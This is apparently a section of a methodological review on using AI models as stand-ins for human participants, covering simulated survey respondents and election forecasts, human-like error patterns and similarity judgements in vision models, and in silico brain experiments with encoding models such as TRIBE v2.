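A recall probe tests whether a model can reproduce material from its training data. Researchers can give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it supplies the rest, as Ludwig and colleagues did with congressional bills, or ask it to identify the study a question came from. An exact continuation of a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. Failure to continue a passage proves little, because a model may have learned a result without being able to quote the source. Identifying a study also does not show that the model used information about the study in its answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, identified the global warming experiment but still badly underestimated its effect on beliefs.

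If a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it for the test questions and their results. This can rule out exact copies, but paraphrases and news reports of the same findings are harder to find. Researchers also can't use this method on most leading commercial models.

Researchers can test a closed model on results that appeared after its training data ended, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did with unpublished studies. The model cannot recall those results if the cutoff date is correct and nobody circulated them earlier, but it may still recall similar ones. A new poll on presidential approval, for example, will resemble many polls in its training data.

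If researchers fix a model's predictions before a survey begins, the results cannot have influenced them. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this for an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and 258 earlier answers of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, and had it answer 22 questions introduced in 2026. They registered the predictions in July, before 1,161 residents answered the questions.

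The researchers wanted to help survey designers choose among draft questions, so they tested whether the model ranked the questions correctly, for example from lowest to highest average answer. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. To estimate the noise ceiling, they split the human respondents into random halves and compared the orders from each half.

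| What the questions were ranked by | Model and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model could not have produced these results by recalling the 2026 answers. Two statistical forecasts based on the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer. The model did not reliably identify the questions on which people's answers varied most. Its failure on ideology is less informative, because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that the ranking of the gaps differed even between the two halves of the human sample.

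Even with a good ranking, the model could be far off on individual questions. It predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5 percent had. The correlation for average answers is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 0.90, because it is based on only 22 questions.

### The 2026 Senate test

Elections provide a check that does not depend on another survey. In November 2026, Verasight published a test on 14 competitive US Senate races, using forecasts it had fixed five weeks before the vote. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

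The researchers compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day, using the root-mean-square error. They squared the error in each race's margin, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large misses counted heavily.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
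| Error remaining without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. For the simulated voters, 8.3² − 5.7² = 36.4, and its square root is 6.0. About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods came from the simulation's larger lean towards Republicans.

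The polls were an undemanding standard in 2026. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that final polling averages understated Democratic support in several major races and had the wrong candidate ahead in South Carolina's Senate election. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) attributes most of the polls' error in the national House vote to wrong assumptions about who would vote. The simulation may have had a similar problem, because it relied on the 2024 results and made its largest errors among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

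Verasight, which sells human surveys, again had a commercial interest in the result, and Morris, who co-wrote the test, also runs polls with the company. Freezing the forecasts kept anyone from adjusting them after the vote to produce a bad result, but it could not ensure that the system was as good as a competitor's. The fourteen races provide less evidence than fourteen independent ones would, because a national swing affects all of them at once, and a difference of one correctly called winner could easily be luck. The test is good evidence that this system did not beat the polls, but because it covered one system in one election, it is weak evidence about how large the gap would be with another system or in another year.

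### Why simulated group differences can shrink or grow

Verasight also compared its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between demographic groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The digital twins that Smith and colleagues tested at Pew tended to exaggerate such differences.

The way the systems produced answers may be part of the reason, but it cannot be all of it. Verasight asked for probabilities, which avoids the exaggeration that comes from giving everyone in a group that group's most likely answer. But Chen and colleagues' models exaggerated differences even when they gave percentages.

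The personas also differed. Pew described real people using their own earlier answers. For the national system that Verasight had tested in June, Morris and colleagues started with census records, which do not include political views, and used separate statistical models to predict each persona's party, ideology and past vote. Separate predictions can produce personas that are less consistent than real people, such as a Republican with liberal views, and a language model may give moderate answers for them. In that test, the simulated answers for Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split, with average errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. The Senate test extended Verasight's existing system to the states, so it may have the same weakness.

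The choice of questions may affect the results as much as the choice of personas. In a Senate race, some groups vote overwhelmingly for one party, so a model can overstate the gap between them only slightly but can understate it by a lot. On the many opinion questions where groups hardly differ, the reverse is true.

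## Vision models compared with human perception

A language model's training data may already include the results of a survey used to test it, but researchers can test a vision model on new pictures. They usually compare vision models with people by measuring how often each recognises distorted pictures, whether both fail on the same pictures, and whether their judgments of which objects look alike match.

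### Texture, shape and distorted pictures

By the late 2010s, neural networks could match people on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. To find out what the networks were relying on, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People usually identified these pictures by shape. But when shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent and almost no probability to any kind of cat. The same type of network learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on photographs repainted in various artistic styles, so that texture no longer helped identify the object.

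Three years later, the gap between models and people had narrowed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy images. On most kinds, the best models were at least as accurate as people. The amount of training data mattered more than the design of the network. Several newer models also relied more on shape than older ones, though still less than people. The comparison somewhat favoured the models, because people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that limited further visual processing.

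### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

A model and a person can both recognise 80 percent of pictures and fail on different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that the model and the person both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share we would see if their errors were independent. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). When both accuracies are 80 percent, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The table gives three possible results for 100 pictures.

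| | Unrelated errors | Some shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 | 80 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 |
| κ | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when a model and a person are equally accurate, κ can be read as the fraction of pictures on which the model copies the person's success or failure. A model would get a κ of 0.38 if it copied the person on 38 percent of the pictures and responded independently on the rest.

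In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen standard networks on line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The networks and people made errors on the same images about as often as expected by chance (κ close to zero). People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that models trained on larger datasets often made more human-like errors, but a substantial gap remained.

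A model can also score low on κ because it is more accurate than people, and a model that never errs always scores zero. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 95. Even if the person also misses all five pictures that the model misses, observed agreement is 0.85 and expected agreement is 0.77, so κ cannot exceed 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35.

The measure is also noisy. With 400 pictures, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and models in the 2021 study. Klein and colleagues reanalysed that study and confirmed that people agree with one another more than with models, but found that many of the differences between models could have been due to chance. They recommend using at least 1,000 pictures, difficult enough that accuracy is around 75 percent.

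### Harder pictures and newer models

The same distortion can barely affect a picture at one strength and make it unrecognisable at another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore regrouped the 2021 data by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy. They left out the pictures on which people could only guess, because wrong guesses reveal almost nothing about how people see.

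Which type of model was most human-like depended on how difficult the pictures were. On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. On very difficult pictures the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, did well at both levels. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, but the models dated from about 2022 or earlier, and each distortion level had only four human participants.

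Some newer models reach that level on one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already identified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people's errors as people were with one another's. The median consistency of the other 30 was 78 percent of the human level. Their higher accuracy may explain part of this shortfall but is unlikely to explain all of it, because several models were as accurate as those four but had less human-like errors. Eighty silhouettes are also too few to measure κ precisely.

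Athreya and Malladi also gave the models three other tasks: finding the odd colour among three chart marks, counting the coloured series in a chart, and finding the odd object among three photographs. The models' rankings on different tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. A designer who wants a model to stand in for people reading a chart therefore needs to test it on that kind of chart reading, because a good score on silhouettes is weak evidence that it will do well there.

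### Which objects look alike

Most data on visual similarity come from the odd-one-out task described earlier. The largest collection, THINGS, contains 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 photographs of objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) used these choices to train vision models to match human similarity judgements more closely.

Even millions of choices cover only a small part of what a vision model can represent, so the researchers built a stand-in for the human judges. They adjusted a large vision model until it predicted 61.7 percent of the THINGS choices, compared with a noise ceiling of 66.7 percent. They used this "teacher" to generate as many artificial judgements as they needed about sets of three ImageNet photographs, then trained other vision models to reproduce them.

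To test the result, the researchers collected new human choices involving both broad distinctions, such as between animals and vehicles, and fine distinctions within a category. On broad distinctions, the original models matched people's majority choice only 36 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Training raised this to the 66 to 69 percent reported earlier. On fine distinctions, most models started between 46 and 58 percent, and all finished between 59 and 63 percent, slightly below the human figure of 66 percent.

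One original model placed lizards close to plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, but after training it placed them close to other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On broad distinctions, its correlation with the time people took to decide rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The new training also made the models better at recognising objects. In 32 of 40 comparisons, they classified pictures more accurately when given one labelled example of each category. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool vision models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Such models may not require human judgements, since *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports human-like representations from training on very broad distinctions.

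Two observers can also have different reasons for judging the same objects similar. To examine these reasons, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had vision-language models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items in a space so that similar ones are close together. They rotated and stretched each model's space to fit one based on human ratings, and compared the two dimension by dimension.

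GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the corresponding human dimensions at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red versus green. The red-green correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions instead of eight, so the model's ratings contained the colour information.

The researchers then used each space to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories, using a standard psychological theory that people put an object into the category whose remembered examples it most resembles. The predictions were more accurate with the spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 than with the one from human ratings. One likely reason is that most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy, while the models could rate every pair. The sorting data provided a check that did not depend on those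 ratings.

### When refitting hides the differences between models

Researchers often refit a model's features to human data before scoring it, because a model may represent the right properties but weight them wrongly. Suppose one network gives the most weight to size and another to whether something is an animal. Given an elephant, a mouse and a bus, the first picks the mouse as the odd one out and the second picks the bus. If people pick the bus, refitting can make both networks pick it too, so their scores reveal little about which was more human-like before refitting.

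Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is. They simulated data from one of the competing models so that they would know the right answer, since nobody knows exactly which features people use.

The researchers started with 20 vision models and refitted each to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset, replacing the model's features with weighted sums of the original ones. People match the majority choice of others about 68 percent of the time, so the researchers made each model's choices equally variable. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial choices, refitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch, including the one that had generated them, and scored every model on choices about new pictures. If the method works, the model that generated the data should score highest.

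| Artificial choices used for refitting | How often the model that produced them scored highest |
|---|---|
| Thousands | below 20% |
| 100,000 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | just below 80% |

In simulations with 100,000 choices, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of small experiments, a model other than the one that produced the data scored highest more than half the time. This result comes from 600 simulations, with each of the 20 models producing the data in 30 of them. Picking a model at random would be right 5 percent of the time.

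The mistakes followed a pattern in which one version of CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, repeatedly scored highest on data that other models had produced. Limiting every model to 500 features did not help, so the mistakes were not simply due to some models having more weights to adjust. The models that refitting had changed most were the hardest to identify from their own data. Adding ten more models lowered the success rate with 4.2 million choices to about 70 percent.

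Scoring models without refitting makes them easier to tell apart, but they predict people's choices much less accurately. Telling models apart is also harder in real studies than in these simulations, because none of the candidates is the human visual system. Muttenthaler and colleagues' scores are therefore good evidence that their trained models predict human judgements, but a ranking of refitted networks is weak evidence about which one works like human vision. Avitan and Golan tested only odd-one-out choices, so their rates may not apply to other data. They suggest testing people on pictures for which the models predict different choices, a method covered in a later section.

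### Whether better recognition still brings better models of vision

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted primate vision better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has stopped and may have reversed. They used Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that compares models with brain recordings and behaviour. The best predictions of neural activity in a late stage of the monkey visual system improved until models reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet. At that point, the best models explained about half of the variation in the activity, and more accurate models explained less.

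In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 model more accurate than people on ImageNet, likewise predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small model from 2019. A third comparison used a game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that help identify an object. The best model's map of important parts captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate models matched people less closely because they relied more on backgrounds and other clues that people consider unimportant.

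The decline can be avoided. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had highlighted, the networks also became better at predicting the responses of monkey neurons. Linsley and colleagues therefore recommend training networks on experience closer to an animal's. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a success of this kind, in which models that learn from several views of a scene match people at perceiving 3D shape.

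Other evidence points to a plateau instead of a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions. As the models and their training data grew, the match with brain recordings levelled off at about 0.48 out of a best possible 1, while the match with how people and monkeys confuse objects kept improving. The fitted curve for behaviour, 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06), where C is training compute, approaches a perfect match so slowly that halving the remaining mismatch would take about 100,000 times as much compute (2^(1/0.06)).

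Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found that models' predictions plateaued on eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. The curve they fitted can rise or flatten but cannot fall, so it would hide a small decline. However, large models left out of the fit, including several widely used ones, followed the same curves. The two research groups also sorted the models differently, one by accuracy and the other by training resources. They agree that better object recognition alone no longer improves predictions of the visual system, but whether those predictions are getting worse remains unsettled.

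### What benchmark scores leave untested

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) objects to using such benchmarks as evidence about how people see. A benchmark ranks models by how well they predict responses to a set of pictures, but a high score does not show which features the predictions depend on. Suppose shape and texture point to the same object in 95 of 100 photographs. A network that uses only texture will then agree at least 95 percent of the time with people who use only shape. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change one feature and hold the other constant, as in the picture of the cat with elephant skin. Bowers and colleagues argue that networks explain almost none of what psychologists have learned from such experiments.

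Later results support part of the objection. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 networks group textures into human categories such as "striped" and "woven". The correlation between how well the networks did this and their average Brain-Score was −0.13, but with only 12 networks, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that trained and untrained networks sometimes predict human brain responses about equally well while capturing different parts of them. This weakens Cao and Yamins's case for shared mechanisms, which relied partly on untrained networks making worse predictions.

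The article drew 29 published commentaries. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) replies that a successful model must explain observational data as well as the results of controlled experiments, so benchmarks still have a role. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), Linsley and Serre agree that networks often use different strategies from people and add that the problem grows with scale. They blame the training data and learning methods. The success of networks trained to use the same parts of a picture as people supports this view. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes that networks are valuable scientific tools but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

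In their response, Bowers and his co-authors accept that networks will play an important part in modelling human vision, but the two sides still disagree about what models are for and how to compare them with people. *MindSet* (2024), a set of software tools for testing networks on key psychological experiments, removes some of the practical difficulty by making such tests almost as convenient as a benchmark.

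The objection applies most strongly to claims that a high score shows a shared mechanism. A mismatch is still informative, as it was with GPT-3.5's moral judgements. A low κ between a model and people of similar accuracy is therefore good evidence that the model and the people recognise objects differently.

### Uses that do not depend on the mechanism

Software that compresses photographs has to discard information without visibly damaging the picture, but counting changed pixels is a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the left changes most of its pixels but is almost invisible. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang and colleagues instead compared the internal features a network computes for the original and altered images. They tested the method against people's judgements of which of two altered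 images looked more like the original.

Bowers and colleagues' objection does not apply to this use, or to the brain–computer interfaces that Avitan and Golan mention, because both need only accurate predictions. But an engineer who trains software to maximise the predicted quality should then collect new human ratings, because the software may learn to exploit the network's errors and produce images that score well but look wrong to people.

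Muttenthaler and colleagues measured their gains in object recognition on labelled photographs, so those gains also don't depend on the mechanism. Psychologists can use similarity ratings from a vision-language model in the same way, as Sanders and colleagues did with rocks, provided they check the resulting predictions against people's behaviour on each new type of object.

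## Experiments run on models of the brain

An encoding model can predict brain responses to new material without a scanner, so researchers can use it to simulate a brain experiment, called an in silico experiment. Simulation costs far less than scanning people, but its results are only as accurate as the model's predictions for the new material.

### How an encoding model works

*The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) sets out the standard procedure. Volunteers watch films or listen to stories while fMRI records activity in about 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels. The researcher describes the stimulus at each moment with a list of features, such as the amount of motion on the screen or the internal activity of a neural network. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the list also includes the features from several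 seconds earlier. A regression then gives each feature a weight, separately for each voxel.

For a voxel with responses yᵢ and features xᵢⱼ, ridge regression chooses the weights wⱼ that minimise:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, scaled by α. With a single feature, the solution is w = Σxy / (Σx² + α). Suppose the feature is 1 for two pictures with faces and −1 for two without, and the voxel's responses, measured from its average, are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Then Σxy is 8 and Σx² is 4, so the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1.6 with α = 1. With the penalty, the model predicts a response 1.6 above average to any new picture with a face.

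The researcher then correlates the model's predictions with measured responses to new stimuli. Showing each of these stimuli several times makes it possible to separate the repeatable part of the response from the noise. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives the noise ceiling from the two variances:

noise ceiling = √(variance of the true response / variance of the measured response)

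If the true response has a variance of 4 and noise adds 6, the ceiling is √(4/10) = 0.63. A model that reaches a correlation of 0.41 has a normalised score of 0.41/0.63, or 0.65. Averaging three presentations of each stimulus would cut the noise variance to 2 and raise the ceiling to 0.82. The same model would then reach a correlation of 0.53, but its normalised score would still be 0.65. Raw correlations from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. However, dividing by a very low ceiling can produce a normalised score above 1, so *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* never lets the ceiling fall below 0.3.

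Even a high score does not show what information a voxel responds to, because features of natural scenes occur together. In one of Dupré la Tour and colleagues' examples, labels for the objects and actions in film clips predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to much simpler properties. When the researchers added a measure of motion to the same model, the labels contributed to the predictions only in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies.

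### Simulating an experiment

Many classic brain studies compare two conditions. In *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024) give the example of finding areas that respond more to action words than to object words of similar length and frequency. To simulate this study, a researcher runs both lists through the language model behind the encoding model, predicts each voxel's response, and subtracts the average for object words from the average for action words, as the original researchers did with their scans.

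Studies of this contrast often use fewer than 100 words per condition, so a few unusual words can distort the result. A simulation can use thousands, and can separate actions of the hand, foot and mouth, which activate different brain areas. Jain and colleagues recommend simulation for choosing which words and contrasts to test, and for checking whether an effect found with isolated words also appears in natural language. They regard simulation as a complement to experiments on people, which they say should follow it.

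Some simulated experiments would be impossible with people. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from scratch to predict how four people's brains responded to photographs, with a separate network for each of four visual areas. The networks reached about 65 percent of the noise ceiling, matching a network trained to recognise objects in a million photographs. Khosla and Wehbe then repeated the training without any pictures of the category an area prefers, such as faces. The retrained networks still showed most of the preference, which suggests that the face area responds to general visual patterns that faces contain. But the four people had seen faces all their lives, so the experiment cannot show how a brain would develop without seeing faces.

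### TRIBE v2

Researchers have usually fitted a separate encoding model for each person and kind of stimulus. TRIBE v2, which Meta's researchers described in May 2026, is a single model for many people and kinds of stimulus. It learned from only 25 of the 720 people in its data:

| Training material | People | Hours of scans |
|---|---|---|
| The television series *Friends* and four films | 4 | 269 |
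| Podcast stories | 8 | 86 |
| Three-second video clips | 10 | 62 |
| Silent videos | 3 | 35 |
| Total | 25 | 452 |

Three existing networks convert text, sound and video, respectively, into features twice a second. d'Ascoli and colleagues left these networks unchanged and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to combine their features over 100 seconds. Once a second, a final layer converts the result into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the brain's surface and 8,802 voxels deeper inside. During training, the researchers randomly hid the text, sound or video so that the model could also handle a podcast or a silent film. The final layer normally has separate weights for each person, but the researchers used a shared set in a random tenth of cases. The model uses the shared weights to predict the responses of people who were not in the training data.

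The team tested the model on the other 695 people. In the cleanest dataset, 176 people watched films in an especially powerful scanner. The model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, higher than most individual scans did. The typical person's scan had a correlation of about 0.2. If each person's activity were a shared response plus independent noise, this would imply a noise ceiling of about 0.94 for the average of so many people. By this rough calculation, TRIBE v2 explains less than a fifth of the variance in the shared response.

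Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of training data per person, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling therefore brings the same gain, so going from 30 hours to 60 helps as much as going from one to two. The curve comes from the four people who watched *Friends*, and it does not show how quickly more data would improve predictions for new people or new kinds of experiment.

### Classic findings and a harder test

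To test TRIBE v2 on controlled experiments, d'Ascoli and colleagues used Individual Brain Charting, a project that scanned the same people during many standard tasks. They gave the model pictures lasting one second, took its predicted response five seconds later, and subtracted the average response to other categories. The predicted responses to faces, places, bodies and written characters appeared in the areas known to respond most strongly to each category.

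It also reproduced several findings about language. Speech activated language areas more than other sounds did, and sentences produced a response more concentrated in the left half of the brain than word lists did. Descriptions of emotional pain activated two areas more strongly than descriptions of physical pain. These simulations differed somewhat from the original experiments. The researchers translated French sentences into English and had a computer read them aloud. For one comparison of speech with non-speech, they could not obtain the original film, so they used clips from a dataset that had also supplied training material.

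An independent test gave a more mixed result. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) used charts from a 2018 study in which 20 people answered questions about bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts. Across two experiments, the 2018 study found 14 differences in brain-surface activity between the two chart types. TRIBE v2 predicted the right direction for 11 of them.

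Always guessing that surface charts produce the stronger response would have been right 8 times. Tossing a coin for each difference would give 11 or more correct answers about 3 percent of the time. But the differences are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were. Most of the matches were in visual areas. In frontal areas the predicted differences were close to zero, possibly because the participants had a question to answer and the model did not. In the left superior parietal area, which helps process spatial information, the model predicted a stronger response to surface charts, but people had responded more to bubble charts. The missing question is less likely to explain that mismatch.

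Using still pictures may have added to the errors. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), from members of the Meta team, describes this use as "significantly out-of-distribution" because the model learned from videos with natural motion. But the pictures of faces and places were also still, so unfamiliar material does not always make the model fail, though it does make failures harder to anticipate.

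### A brain that only watches

d'Ascoli and colleagues consider it a fundamental limitation that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer. The model receives what a person sees and hears, but not what the person is trying to do. Goals matter even in vision, since Jain and colleagues cite evidence that looking for one category of object changes what visual areas respond to. A simulated study of attention, decisions or movement would therefore leave out the process under study.

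TRIBE v2 also does not cover touch, smell or balance, and its training data come from healthy volunteers, so it does not represent development or disease. Because fMRI is slow, the model cannot capture events that last milliseconds. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), such models also do not explain how receptors or connections between brain areas produce the activity they predict. A researcher could not use TRIBE v2 to find out how blocking a receptor would change the brain's response to a film.

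Predicted brain activity also can't be assumed to measure interest or enjoyment. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) combined the predicted activity across the brain's surface into one number for each second of a video. This number did not predict which moments viewers replayed. A different summary of the activity might do better, but an advertiser would need evidence from viewers before relying on one.

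### Known findings and new predictions

The reproduced findings are weaker evidence for TRIBE v2 than one might expect from their number. The training scans already contained the response of the brain's face area to the many faces in *Friends*, so the model could learn that response without anyone specifying that the area exists. Any model that fits the scans reasonably well should reproduce the finding. Researchers who know the right answer can also adjust a simulation until it produces that answer, or choose findings that the model is likely to reproduce.

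Publishing a prediction that other plausible models do not make, and then scanning people, tests a model more strongly than checking whether it reproduces the face area. Suppose a good model would reproduce the face area 95 percent of the time and a mediocre one 90 percent. Reproducing it then multiplies the odds that the model is good by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a good model would correctly predict a surprising new result 70 percent of the time and a mediocre one 20 percent, a correct prediction multiplies the odds by 3.5.

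### Why different models predict equally well

Even correct predictions of brain activity may not show which model resembles the brain. Suppose a brain area responds only to people and outdoor scenes. Two networks that represent both will predict its activity equally well, even if they have nothing else in common.

Vision networks share some features with each other and with the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions, or independent patterns of activity, in networks with different designs, training tasks and starting weights. They measured how well each dimension could be predicted from the other networks and from the brain activity of eight people. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little connection to the brain, while the most widely shared were also the most brain-like. When Chen and Bonner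 reduced each network to its ten or even five most shared dimensions, its similarity to the visual cortex did not fall. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that dimensions shared across 162 models also predict activity in monkeys' visual cortex and people's similarity judgements.

This complicates Cao and Yamins's argument that networks trained to recognise objects predict brain activity because they share mechanisms with the brain. Training matters, since the dimensions that untrained networks shared were much less brain-like. But networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect rotated images learned many of the same brain-like dimensions, so accurate predictions of a brain area's activity are weak evidence that the area is built for recognising objects. Agreement between several networks on a simulated result is also weak confirmation,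 because they may all rely on the same few features.

Language models can predict activity in the brain's visual areas without receiving any images. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, July 2026) used scans of eight people who had looked at 906 photographs without captions. Each photograph was then paired with six captions, one from a person and five from vision-language models. Five language models trained only on text turned the captions into features, and ridge regression related these features to activity in areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places.

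The best caption features predicted this activity almost as well as vision-model features. Human captions, which averaged 11 words, were the least predictive. With the richest machine captions, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.37 in body areas and from 0.32 to 0.36 in place areas. Averaging five human captions per photograph gave results comparable to one machine caption, so single human captions did worse partly because they were noisy. Models trained to represent the meaning of whole texts did better than models trained only to predict the next word. The best captions predicted people's judgements of which photographs were alike better than every vision model in the comparison did.

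These visual areas respond to categories such as people, animals and places, which captions also mention, so the areas need not be processing language. Chen and Bonner's results fit this explanation. In the late layers of their networks, the 100 most shared dimensions grouped photographs somewhat as captions did (a correlation of 0.37), while the 100 least shared showed no such relationship. People or vision-language models wrote the captions from the photographs, so the captions also contained visual information. Bavaresco and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the areas carry information about what a scene contains, but do not show how the brain extracts it.

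Fitting competing features together can narrow the possibilities, as it did for motion and object labels. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) combined simple visual features with written descriptions of films. The visual features helped predict activity across much of the brain's surface, while the descriptions contributed mainly in areas involved in vision and attention. Testing only one set of features could not have separated their contributions.

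### Working backwards from a response

Researchers can also invert an encoding model by choosing a response and searching for a stimulus that would produce it. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) started with an arbitrary image and calculated which small changes would raise the predicted activity of one brain area relative to the rest. They made those changes and repeated the process 3,000 times.

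The images for early visual areas contained small edges, and those for later areas contained larger curves. Images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths, while those for the place area contained only parallel lines and no recognisable scene. Two models that are equally accurate on ordinary films may produce different images when inverted, so inversion can reveal differences that an accuracy score misses. The images need to be interpreted cautiously, though, because Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had produced.

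The best face image raised the predicted activity of the face area to 0.34, about four times the 0.08 for an ordinary photograph of a face. The image may capture what the area responds to, or the search may have found an error in the model. Searching for the highest prediction favours errors, much as reporting the best of many configurations does. The search also moves towards images unlike natural ones, for which the training data provide no check on the model. Only new recordings can show whether such an image excites a real face area more than a photograph does.

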